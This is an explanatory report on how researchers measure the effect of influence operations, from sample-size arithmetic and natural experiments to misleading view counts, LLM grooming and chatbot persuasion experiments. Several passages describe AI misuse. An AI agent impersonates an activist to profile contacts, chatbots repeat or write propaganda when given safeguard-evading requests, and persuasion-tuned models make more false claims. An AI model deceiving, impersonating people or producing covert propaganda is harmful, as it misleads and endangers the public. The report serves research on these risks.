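Even a perfect experiment can miss an effect if it has too few participants. Suppose that support for a candidate is 50% and an operation raises it to 50.5%. A researcher surveys one group that saw the content and another that didn't, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the study's statistical power). The researcher also accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

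n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.505 × 0.495) / 0.005² ≈ 157,000

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much answers vary from person to person, and 0.005 is the half-point effect. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect ten times as large takes a hundredth of the people, or about 1,560 per group for a shift of five points.

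If 0.5% of Wisconsin's voters had switched from Trump to Clinton in 2016, the margin would have moved by one point and Clinton would have won the state. An operation could therefore change who governs a country through an effect too small for nearly any survey to detect.

The main comparison in Bail and colleagues had 44 people in one group and 1,106 in the other, so by the same arithmetic it could have detected only a large effect. With a single yes-or-no question, the difference would have to exceed 20 percentage points to be detected reliably. The study's repeated interviews and finer scales make it more sensitive than that, but not enough to detect an effect of half a point.

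Researchers need fewer people if they ask the same ones twice, because most voters don't switch sides during a campaign and so there is less random variation in the results. If 5% of people switch in one direction or the other, detecting the half-point effect takes about 31,000 people per group instead of 157,000. This is how Eady and colleagues got a fairly narrow interval from only 1,496 respondents.

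It also helps to study only the people who saw the content. If a tenth of the electorate saw it, a half-point shift overall means a five-point shift among those people, which 1,560 per group would be enough to detect. But the researcher has to know who they are. (Simulated populations can be as large as anyone likes, but they contain no voters.)

### Holidays, hills and television signals

In a natural experiment, something unrelated to the audience's opinions determines who is exposed to an operation, or when. Russian public holidays created one for the Internet Research Agency. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, found that the Agency's English-language posting on Twitter fell by 35% on those days. Russian holidays give American voters no reason to change their minds, so if something in American politics changes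 on those days, the drop in posting is a possible cause.

The researchers looked at 15 holidays between November 2014 and November 2016. On the betting site PredictIt, the Republicans' implied chance of winning the presidency was about one percentage point lower on those holidays than on the surrounding days, and the Democrats' was about one point higher.

This is the only one of the three studies of the Agency that found anything resembling an effect, and it is weak evidence that the Agency changed any votes. It covered only fifteen holidays. The odds measure a candidate's chance of winning rather than their share of the vote, and in a close race a trivial change in expected votes can move the odds by a point. It is also hard to see how one quiet day could alter an election months away, so traders may have been responding to that day's online conversation. The researchers found no holiday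 effect on the odds for 2020, but they had only eight holidays to study, all very early in the campaign.

A natural experiment fails if the accident can affect the outcome in some other way. Almond and colleagues mention that on those days Agency staff were probably also posting less on Facebook, on Instagram and from undetected Twitter accounts, so they don't attribute the whole change in odds to the posts they could count.

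Broadcasting offers better natural experiments because hills and distance block signals. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) studied Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that called for the extermination of Rwanda's Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Rwanda's terrain gave some villages good reception and left others nearby with little or none. The study compared each village's mapped radio coverage with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. Villages with coverage one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between villages) had 12 to 13% more participants. By these estimates, the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of participation in the genocide.

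Villages with good reception might have been more violent for some other reason. To check this, Yanagizawa-Drott ran the same test on another station, which did not incite genocide, and found no effect. But the method measures who could receive RTLM, not who listened, and prosecutions are an imperfect count of who took part.

The station drew an estimated 6,000 people into militia violence in villages that could hear its broadcasts and another 16,000 in neighbouring villages, apparently because people who had heard it recruited others face to face. A study that treated the neighbouring villages as unaffected would have missed most of the effect. The Twitter studies have the same weakness, since someone who never saw a Russian post could still have talked to someone who did.

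In Ukraine, Russian analogue television reached some towns near the border but not neighbouring ones. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) used this difference to study the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014. People who already leaned towards Russia became more likely to support pro-Russian candidates, while people who disliked Russia either didn't change or moved further away. Total support for pro-Russian candidates rose because the region had long contained many sympathisers. Peisakhin and Rozenas concluded from survey evidence that the broadcasts worked mainly by persuading voters, not by getting existing supporters to vote.

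The same broadcasts might have reduced the pro-Russian vote in a region with fewer sympathisers. An average effect near zero can therefore hide real changes in opposite directions. A study should report results separately for people who began on different sides.

### Why broadcasts had larger effects than tweets

The large contrast with Twitter is not surprising, because RTLM was the most popular station in a country where radio was most people's only source of news. Listeners could also learn from it that the government would not punish them for killing. The Agency's tweets were a few posts among more than a hundred from news organisations and politicians. RTLM and Russian television were also open propaganda, and their audiences generally knew whom they were listening to. Their effects show how much propaganda can achieve when it dominates what people hear, but can't be used to estimate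 the effect of fake accounts.

*Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021), a review for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, found the same imbalance in the wider literature. It summarises 82 studies that compared exposed with unexposed people and met a minimum statistical standard. About three quarters concerned traditional mass media, and only 21 concerned social media. The best evidence was for mass-media campaigns lasting four to thirty years and for social media exposure over a few days.

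Both kinds of exposure could change beliefs or behaviour. But the mass-media studies provide better evidence about lasting political results, because several of them measured votes after years of exposure. The short social-media studies often had no follow-up, so nobody knows how long their effects lasted. No study covered weeks or months, the usual length of an election campaign.

Only one of the 82 studies looked at a foreign government's use of social media to sway voters in a democracy. Bateman and colleagues wrongly describe that study, by Bail and colleagues, as covering the 2016 election. A study by Eady and colleagues, published two years later, filled part of that gap.

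The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are larger and more realistic than most earlier work, but they test content that people post openly. Researchers need data held by platforms to measure the effect of a covert operation that has already run. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) examines disputes between researchers and platforms over access to this data under the European Union's Digital Services Act. It reviews studies of state-backed operations on Twitter that used the text of posts, account details, retweets and Twitter's own lists of the operators' accounts. These records show who posted and who reacted, but not who saw a post without reacting. Eady and colleagues had to infer exposure from the accounts people followed. Even that has become harder, because Twitter, now X, ended the free data access that many academics relied on in 2023.

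### The operations that nobody catches

All the studies of real covert operations start from accounts that somebody caught. If clumsy operations are easier to catch, the published cases will make operations in general look less effective than they are.

In a hypothetical set of 100 operations, 20 work and 80 fail. Investigators catch 70% of the failures, because these reuse the same images and leave AI prompts in their articles, but only 20% of the successes. They publish 60 cases, 56 failures and 4 successes, and a reader concludes that 7% of operations work when 20% actually do.

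Journalists can introduce the opposite bias. They tend to notice stories that have already spread, so the cases they uncover may be more successful than average. Which bias is stronger depends on how investigators found the operation, so they should explain this when they publish a case. An AI developer sees only operators who use its own models, so its records would not include someone running a freely downloadable model on a private computer.

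Early detection causes a separate problem. Anthropic closed some operations before they had an audience, and averaging such cases with campaigns that ran for years and were ignored would make AI-enabled operations look weaker than the evidence warrants.

Undetected accounts can distort even a careful study of a known operation. Twitter released its main list of 3,841 Agency accounts in October 2018, and by June 2020 it had published another 1,574 accounts linked to Russia, according to Almond and colleagues. People who saw the operation's posts only from accounts missing from the list would have counted as unexposed. If those posts affected them, comparing the two groups would underestimate the operation's effect.

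## In what ways do views and shares mislead?

Finding out what an operation changed takes surveys, money and months, while anyone can read a view count on the first day. Public reports of new operations therefore often lead with views and shares. These figures overstate an operation's influence if they come from fake accounts, the same people watching repeatedly, people in the wrong country or people who already agreed. They understate it if the operation needed only a few people to see its content, or if it wrote its content for chatbots.

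### Views to order

Anthropic saw a user of the Malaysian election platform request one million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account. Users could choose the number of views for each target, so the resulting count would have reflected the number entered rather than how many Malaysians were interested.

The platform's dashboards also showed millions of views for a senior official's account. Anthropic couldn't verify these figures because the operator's own software had produced them. The views may have been fake, or the software may have reported views that never happened. The company advertised its product as "military-grade" and was pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, so it had good reason to show large numbers.

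Operators who can't build such a platform can buy the same service. Since 2019, researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a centre in Latvia that studies strategic communications, have tested this by paying commercial sellers for fake engagement on non-political posts the researchers created. In the sixth yearly test, they found that fake engagement was still widely available across platforms.

Fake views can lead to real ones. A platform's recommendation software may treat them as a sign of interest and show the post to more people, or a journalist may write about a candidate who seems popular. Only the real viewers who arrive afterwards matter, but the displayed total also includes the fake views.

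### Who watched the war videos?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and fabricated footage of Iranian victories soon spread widely on social media. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) credits a pro-Iranian campaign with more than 145 million views on four platforms in eight days. Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, found AI-made videos of strikes on American aircraft carriers and on the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. Other videos showed an Iranian stealth bomber that doesn't exist.

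Cyabra's *How Iran used AI to fight a war online* reports that 19% of the accounts it analysed were inauthentic. Cyabra attributes about 18 million "potential views", roughly an eighth of the total, to content from fake accounts. Most of the views therefore apparently came from accounts that Cyabra did not class as fake.

One explanation is that Iranian operators made the videos and real people passed them on, in which case the operation broke out. Another is that many of the videos had nothing to do with the Iranian state. Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, reported that some of the false material came from individuals seeking clicks and revenue. X pays users based on the impressions their posts generate, according to Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*. Views of videos that unconnected people made for money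 shouldn't count toward an operation's success.

Cyabra does have evidence of coordination. Accounts shared the same videos with nearly identical captions and published more than a thousand posts in a single burst on 5 March. Cyabra also links the campaign to Iran through hashtags and themes from earlier Iranian operations, but that evidence is weaker because ordinary sympathisers would also use a hashtag such as #prayforiran.

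The total also doesn't show how unevenly the views were spread. One account claimed to be in Los Angeles, but Cyabra judged that it was in Iran. It had 3.3 million views across 44 posts, and 2.9 million of them came from a single video.

Whether the videos reached the right people depends on what Iran wanted. The Brookings analysis suggests that Iran hoped to erode American support for the war. But Cyabra found that much of the content about American forces was in Spanish, and took this as an attempt to reach Latin America and other Spanish-speaking communities. A view in Mexico City could serve the second aim but would do little for the first. Cyabra's total combines views from both audiences, and it counts people more than once if they watched the same video twice or saw it on two platforms.

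Neither Cyabra nor Brookings measured whether viewers came to believe that Iran was winning or turned against the war. Brookings saw early signs of division among President Trump's supporters, but the war could have divided them even without fake videos. The effect of the 145 million views on public opinion is therefore unknown, and although it may have been large, the view count is not evidence of that.

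### From ten million views to 400 changed minds

A rough calculation shows how much can disappear between a view and a changed mind. Suppose an operation gets 10 million views. A tenth of them are real and come from the target audience, which leaves 1 million. Each person saw the content ten times on average, so the audience was 100,000 people. A fifth of them, or 20,000, are open to persuasion on the subject, and the content has a two-point effect on that group. The operation has changed 400 minds:

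10,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 10 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 400

That is one changed mind for every 25,000 views. The inputs are invented, and other plausible ones give very different answers:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of views that are real and in the target audience | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Views per person | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of people open to persuasion | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Effect on those people, in percentage points | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
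| Changed minds | Less than 1 | 400 | 62,500 |

The number of views is the same in every column, so an analyst who knows only that number can't tell whether an operation changed nobody's mind or changed enough minds to swing a close regional election.

Such a calculation can easily discount twice for people who can't be persuaded. If an experiment finds a two-point effect across a whole sample, that figure already accounts for the people who would never change their minds. Multiplying it by the fifth who are persuadable would discount for the others again, giving 400 when the correct answer is 2,000.

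The average number of views per person can mislead too. An average of ten could mean that 100,000 people each saw ten posts. It could also mean that 99,000 people saw one post and 1,000 people saw about 900 each. Exposure to the Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 was closer to the second pattern, and the heaviest recipients were mostly committed Republicans. Showing them more posts would have added to the view count without reaching many people who could still be persuaded. (Those views would be worth more to an operation that wanted to mobilise its own side.)

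The formula also leaves out people who never saw the content but heard about it from someone who had. In Rwanda, the hate broadcasts had much of their effect this way.

### When reach decides the result

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) reports a calculation of this kind with real data. Many people blamed misinformation on social media for low uptake of the Covid-19 vaccine in the United States, and the researchers set out to estimate how much harm the misinformation had done.

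Researchers ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine content changed their intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 web links, and combined each prediction with the number of American Facebook users who had seen the link.

Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view than unflagged posts that raised doubts about vaccines, but few people saw the flagged ones. The unflagged posts had 46 times the total impact, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. The best-known example was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, over a fifth of the site's American users. It had more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined, according to CIDRAP's *Study: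 Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

In this case reach indicated harm better than falsehood did, because the links differed much more in how many people saw them than in how persuasive they were. Reach could also help compare the harm of an operation's posts, provided the viewers are real and belong to the same audience. An investigator who counted only the false posts could miss the most effective one, which might be a true story with an alarming headline.

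The estimated harm may be too large for two reasons. People in an experiment pay attention to what they are asked to read, while people on Facebook scroll past, so each view may have had less effect on Facebook. The experiments also measured intentions, and some people who say they won't get vaccinated later do. But both problems would affect flagged and unflagged content alike, so the ratio between the two is probably more reliable than the total.

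### Operations that need few viewers

Some operators don't try to reach a large audience. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that used Claude to run fake personas for political clients. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, Anthropic concluded that investigators needed new frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration", in addition to the Breakout Scale.

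A persona of this kind might spend months in a local discussion group and comment only once on an upcoming vote. If 200 members read the comment and it has a ten-point effect because they trust the writer, it changes 20 minds. A thousand such personas would get 200,000 views, a fiftieth of the number in the earlier example, but would change 20,000 minds, fifty times as many.

The ten-point effect is an assumption, and the Anthropic case provides no evidence for it. Group members might ignore political advice from someone they know only online, or become suspicious when a friendly acquaintance suddenly brings up politics. The example shows that a low view count can't rule out a large effect, but it doesn't show that such operations usually work.

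Private conversations are even harder to count. In the operation that Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition, an AI agent posed as a real activist and talked to the activist's contacts inside Iran. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people. They also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history.

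None of those conversations would appear in a public view count, and they played no part in the operation's Category 2 rating. According to Anthropic, the operators were also trying to recruit people inside Iran, and for that purpose a single recruit could matter more than a million views. Whether they recruited anyone is unknown. The 52,000 messages show that people were talking, but this measures only activity. Even if the operators persuaded nobody, the profiles could harm the people in them because they list opposition sympathisers and their arrests.

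In another case, an operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council. The speeches were meant to sound like independent accounts of the war in Sudan and to leave out the Emirates entirely. Anthropic gave the operation a 3 because it was active across several social media platforms, where it had about 300 fake influencer accounts. But the testimony was aimed at a room of diplomats, and even a complete count of those accounts' views would not show whether it had influenced any of them. Anthropic says in its overview that testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it could not confirm that any had reached its intended audience.

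### Silencing one critic

Some operations succeed by silencing people. In a case OpenAI described in February 2026, Chinese operators filed false reports against dissidents. They needed no public audience, so a view count can't show whether they succeeded.

Better signs of success would be whether the platform suspended the critic's account, how long the suspension lasted, and whether the critic posted less afterwards. Suppose a dissident who normally posts 40 times a month posts five times in the month after a wave of false reports and threats. Over the same period, similar but untargeted dissidents drop from 40 posts to 35, perhaps because of a holiday. The comparison suggests the harassment suppressed about 30 posts. That estimate would leave out any effect on the other dissidents, who may have heard what happened and become more careful.

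High view counts could even be a sign that an operation to harass a dissident has failed. If the dissident publishes the threats and newspapers report them, millions of people may see them and the dissident may gain followers.

### Writing for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that copy articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has almost no readers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports an average of 955 visitors a month for its English-language site, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's accounts on X have an average of 23 followers.

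NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, think the network's real audience is AI. A chatbot may pick up a false claim from the text it is trained on, and deliberately putting claims there is known as "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. It may also find the claim on one of the network's pages when it searches the web to answer a question. In both cases the user can read the claim without visiting the site, so the site's visitor count does not change.

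An operation with hardly any readers may be writing for machines, or it may have failed to find readers, so the low traffic does not prove that the network was written for machines. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan was describing his own strategy, which the network's owners may or may not share.

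The number of articles is no better a measure of success. NewsGuard wrote that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but in its own test the chatbots cited 92 of them.

### Why one test found 33% and another 5%

In that test, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 answers, refuted them in 48% and did neither in 18%. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

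Much of the gap comes from how the researchers asked. NewsGuard tested every claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Some of the requests included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions. NewsGuard, for example, asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. (He hadn't, and Donald Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine.)

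NewsGuard later told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that neutral and leading questions together produced wrong answers about 16% of the time, a figure it had left out of its report (Walter and Muros, 2025, *Fact check*). If that figure covers the same 450 answers, those questions produced about 48 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim, and the 150 requests for misinformation produced the other 103, a rate of about 69%.

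The 33% therefore combines two risks. One is that an ordinary user who asks about the news receives Russian propaganda, and 16% is a better estimate of that risk. The other is that a chatbot will write propaganda for someone who asks for it. This second risk is a real problem, but it doesn't show that the Pravda network has influenced anyone, because a propagandist who asks for a false story already knows what it should say.

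Several other differences could explain the remaining gap between 16% and 5%. NewsGuard used leading questions and more chatbots, and it counted an answer as misinformation if the answer repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues got their 416 answers from only 13 questions. Repeating a question shows how consistent a chatbot is but not how it would handle other claims, so a different 13 questions could easily have given a different rate.

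Alyukov and colleagues found that all 34 citations of the Pravda sites came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. They attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search finds mostly propaganda. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all types of question.

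This argument is more convincing about citations than about false answers. Gemini supported false claims more often than any other chatbot in the test but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot provided most of the Pravda citations but usually treated the claims as unverified or disputed. Counting links to Pravda sites would therefore have identified the wrong chatbot as most likely to mislead.

Chatbots might also have repeated the same claims if the network didn't exist. NewsGuard notes that the network's sites copy their material, so a chatbot that blocked all of them could still find the claims in Russian state media. The network's own contribution may therefore be even smaller than the 5% suggests. It would be larger if a Pravda page was the only English version of a story, or if a chatbot treated several copies as independent confirmation.

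### Tests in 2026

The choice of questions still affects the results a great deal. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) has the most alarming figures. GDI, which studies disinformation, deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on contested subjects. This shows how badly chatbots can do on such subjects, but it doesn't show how often people ask about them.

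Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from a single sanctioned outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the claims, 52% refuted them, and the remaining 31% used the outlet's narratives without saying where they came from. A test that recorded only whether an answer was right or wrong would have had to count that last group as one or the other.

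Other tests were more reassuring. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard researchers prepared 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found that leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work had suggested, and even less often when asked general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because those studies used too few models and questions.

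An overall average can hide high exposure among the people an operation wants to reach. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 4.0% of answers in Latvian, 9.8% in English and 34.6% in Russian. Latvia's Russian speakers are an obvious audience for Moscow, and a test in English would have missed most of their exposure.

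These are rates of citation, and an answer can cite a Russian outlet for an accurate fact or to correct the outlet. The rate also did not rise before the election. The researchers concluded that the differences came mainly from how the assistants find their sources, so the 34.6% does not measure what any campaign achieved.

All these tests put prepared questions to chatbots. To estimate how many people receive a false claim, researchers would also need to know how many ask each question. If 2,000 people a month ask about an obscure laboratory and 70% get a false answer, 1,400 people receive one. If a million ask a general question about the war and only 1% get a false answer, 10,000 do. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help researchers estimate how many people ask each question. Researchers would still have to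 find out whether users believed the answers.

### What reach can still show

When an operation tries to persuade the public, its reach limits its effect. If only 3,000 real people saw its posts, it can't have changed more than 3,000 minds directly. That limit is often enough to dismiss an exaggerated claim without a survey. In Kenya, for example, one operator used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50. Anthropic found that the posts never spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, so they are very unlikely to have affected national opinion.

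The limit has to come from a count of people who saw the content. Follower numbers, such as those of the outlets that ran the Bogus Bylines articles, measure only the potential audience.

The count also has to include copies. Anthropic traced one text that a former Sputnik Moldova editor had produced with Claude to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and found no other exact matches. But RIA Novosti, a much larger Russian state outlet, ran slightly different versions of the headline, and other pro-Kremlin publications then republished its article. An investigator who searched only for the exact wording would have concluded that the text reached at most about 2,000 people, but the real audience was probably much larger.

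## How well does AI-generated propaganda persuade?

In experiments where people agree to discuss politics with a chatbot, AI now changes opinions more than champion debaters do. The effect is much smaller when the persuasion is hidden in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested both approaches on the same pool of people and found that two months of hidden persuasion moved opinions about a tenth as far as one open conversation. Most influence operations address people who never agreed to listen, so laboratory results from willing participants are a poor guide to what an operation is likely to achieve.

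### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers ask participants how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after some of them see a persuasive message. They choose at random who sees it, as in the experiment with Chinese influencers' videos. The others are a control group, who see nothing on the subject or chat about something else. If average agreement afterwards is 60 among people who saw the message and 50 in the control group, the persuasion effect is 10 points. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to measure how much of the effect lasts.

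On a 0-to-100 agreement scale, a 10-point effect means that average agreement rose by ten points, which can happen without anyone changing sides. Ten people who each move from 20 to 30 still disagree with the statement, but they raise the average as much as one person who moves from 0 to 100. Other researchers measure the share of people who support a policy, so a 10-point effect in their studies means ten more supporters in every hundred people. Researchers report both kinds of result in percentage points, which makes them easy to confuse.

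In an early test of AI propaganda, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) compared real propaganda articles with articles by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In the control group, which read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real articles and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's. GPT-3, now several generations old, therefore had more than four fifths of the effect of the original propaganda. But participants answered straight after reading, and agreeing with an unfamiliar claim at that moment is a much smaller change than giving up a settled view.

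### Conversation and facts

Later models could also change opinions on familiar subjects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages shifted attitudes even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

The largest experiments used conversations instead of articles. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across all conditions, they raised agreement with the model's position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

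In British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction. But the advantage in the British experiments was only about three points, which a smaller study could easily miss, so the British result is probably the better guide.

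Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive:

- Instructions. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to a person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.
- Extra training. The team trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points for openly available models.
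- Size. Ten times as much computing power in training went with about 1.6 more points.
- Personal information. Giving the model details of the participant's views or background added 0.4 points.

Of these, the extra training is the most relevant to influence operations. It raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator can run a model of that size on a private computer, where no AI company can see the output. The small gain from personal information is more reassuring, given how much effort operators put into profiling voters.

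Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when its instructions stressed facts and 78% when they didn't. Accuracy probably fell because a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up its evidence.

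### Voters and candidates

Opinions about well-known candidates tend to be harder to move than opinions about policies. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could change opinions about candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was around 10 points.

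Lin's team ran a similar test in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, fact-based arguments worked better than discussion of the candidates' personalities. The models had instructions to be truthful but still made some false claims, and made more when arguing for candidates on the right.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), unlike the targets of a covert operation.

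### Better than the experts, given room to write

An operation that replaces skilled people with AI gains persuasive power only if the AI is more persuasive than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

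The AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

Operators who run fake personas face the same constraint. An account that answers every comment instantly with 300 words of statistics looks like a machine, so an operator who wants it to pass for a person has to give up much of the advantage. Even then, each persona is about as persuasive as an expert debater, and the number of personas is limited only by how many the operator can keep online.

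### Getting people to act

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could raise money. After talking to a model or to a canvasser from a British fundraising firm, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

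*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments with 14,779 people, in which models asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. These figures count people who acted, so they are easier to interpret than movement on a scale.

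The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects, but with only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, they could rule out only a strong link. Other results from the same experiments are stronger evidence. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. Changes of opinion came mostly from people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss most of what AI can do for an operation that wants to mobilise its existing supporters.

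### How long the effects last

The effect of a chatbot conversation on opinion fades, but part of it can last a month or more. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reports an experiment on immigration by Chen, Kalla and colleagues in which 57% of the effect remained after five weeks. In the British experiments of 2025, 36 to 42% remained after a month. Lin's team found that about a third remained when they contacted voters again weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

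The longest follow-up was in the contest with human experts. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operator trying to influence an election would therefore gain more from a conversation in the final week than from one months earlier, unless the conversations continued.

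### A Russian site before and after AI

Researchers can rarely measure the effect of AI on a real influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could do so because DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website, switched to AI on an identifiable date. The site posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. From that day, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media, with a slant against Ukraine and the Democrats. They revealed their use of AI by publishing notes that the model had left in the text.

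The researchers examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. It also drew on a wider range of sources. It had previously relied on a few fiercely partisan sites whose articles already had the desired slant, but with AI it could add that slant to mainstream reporting and translate Russian articles.

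As further evidence of breadth, Wack and colleagues report that a measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. It captures how many topics an average article mixes, which isn't quite the same as how many the site covers. A newspaper whose articles each stick to one subject would score low however many subjects it covered.

Researchers tested persuasiveness by showing survey participants articles that a propaganda site published before and after it began using AI. The AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones, and participants found the site no less credible, even though its operators had more than doubled their output. The researchers acknowledge that something else may have changed at the site in the month it adopted AI, but leaked notes leave little doubt that AI did much of the rewriting.

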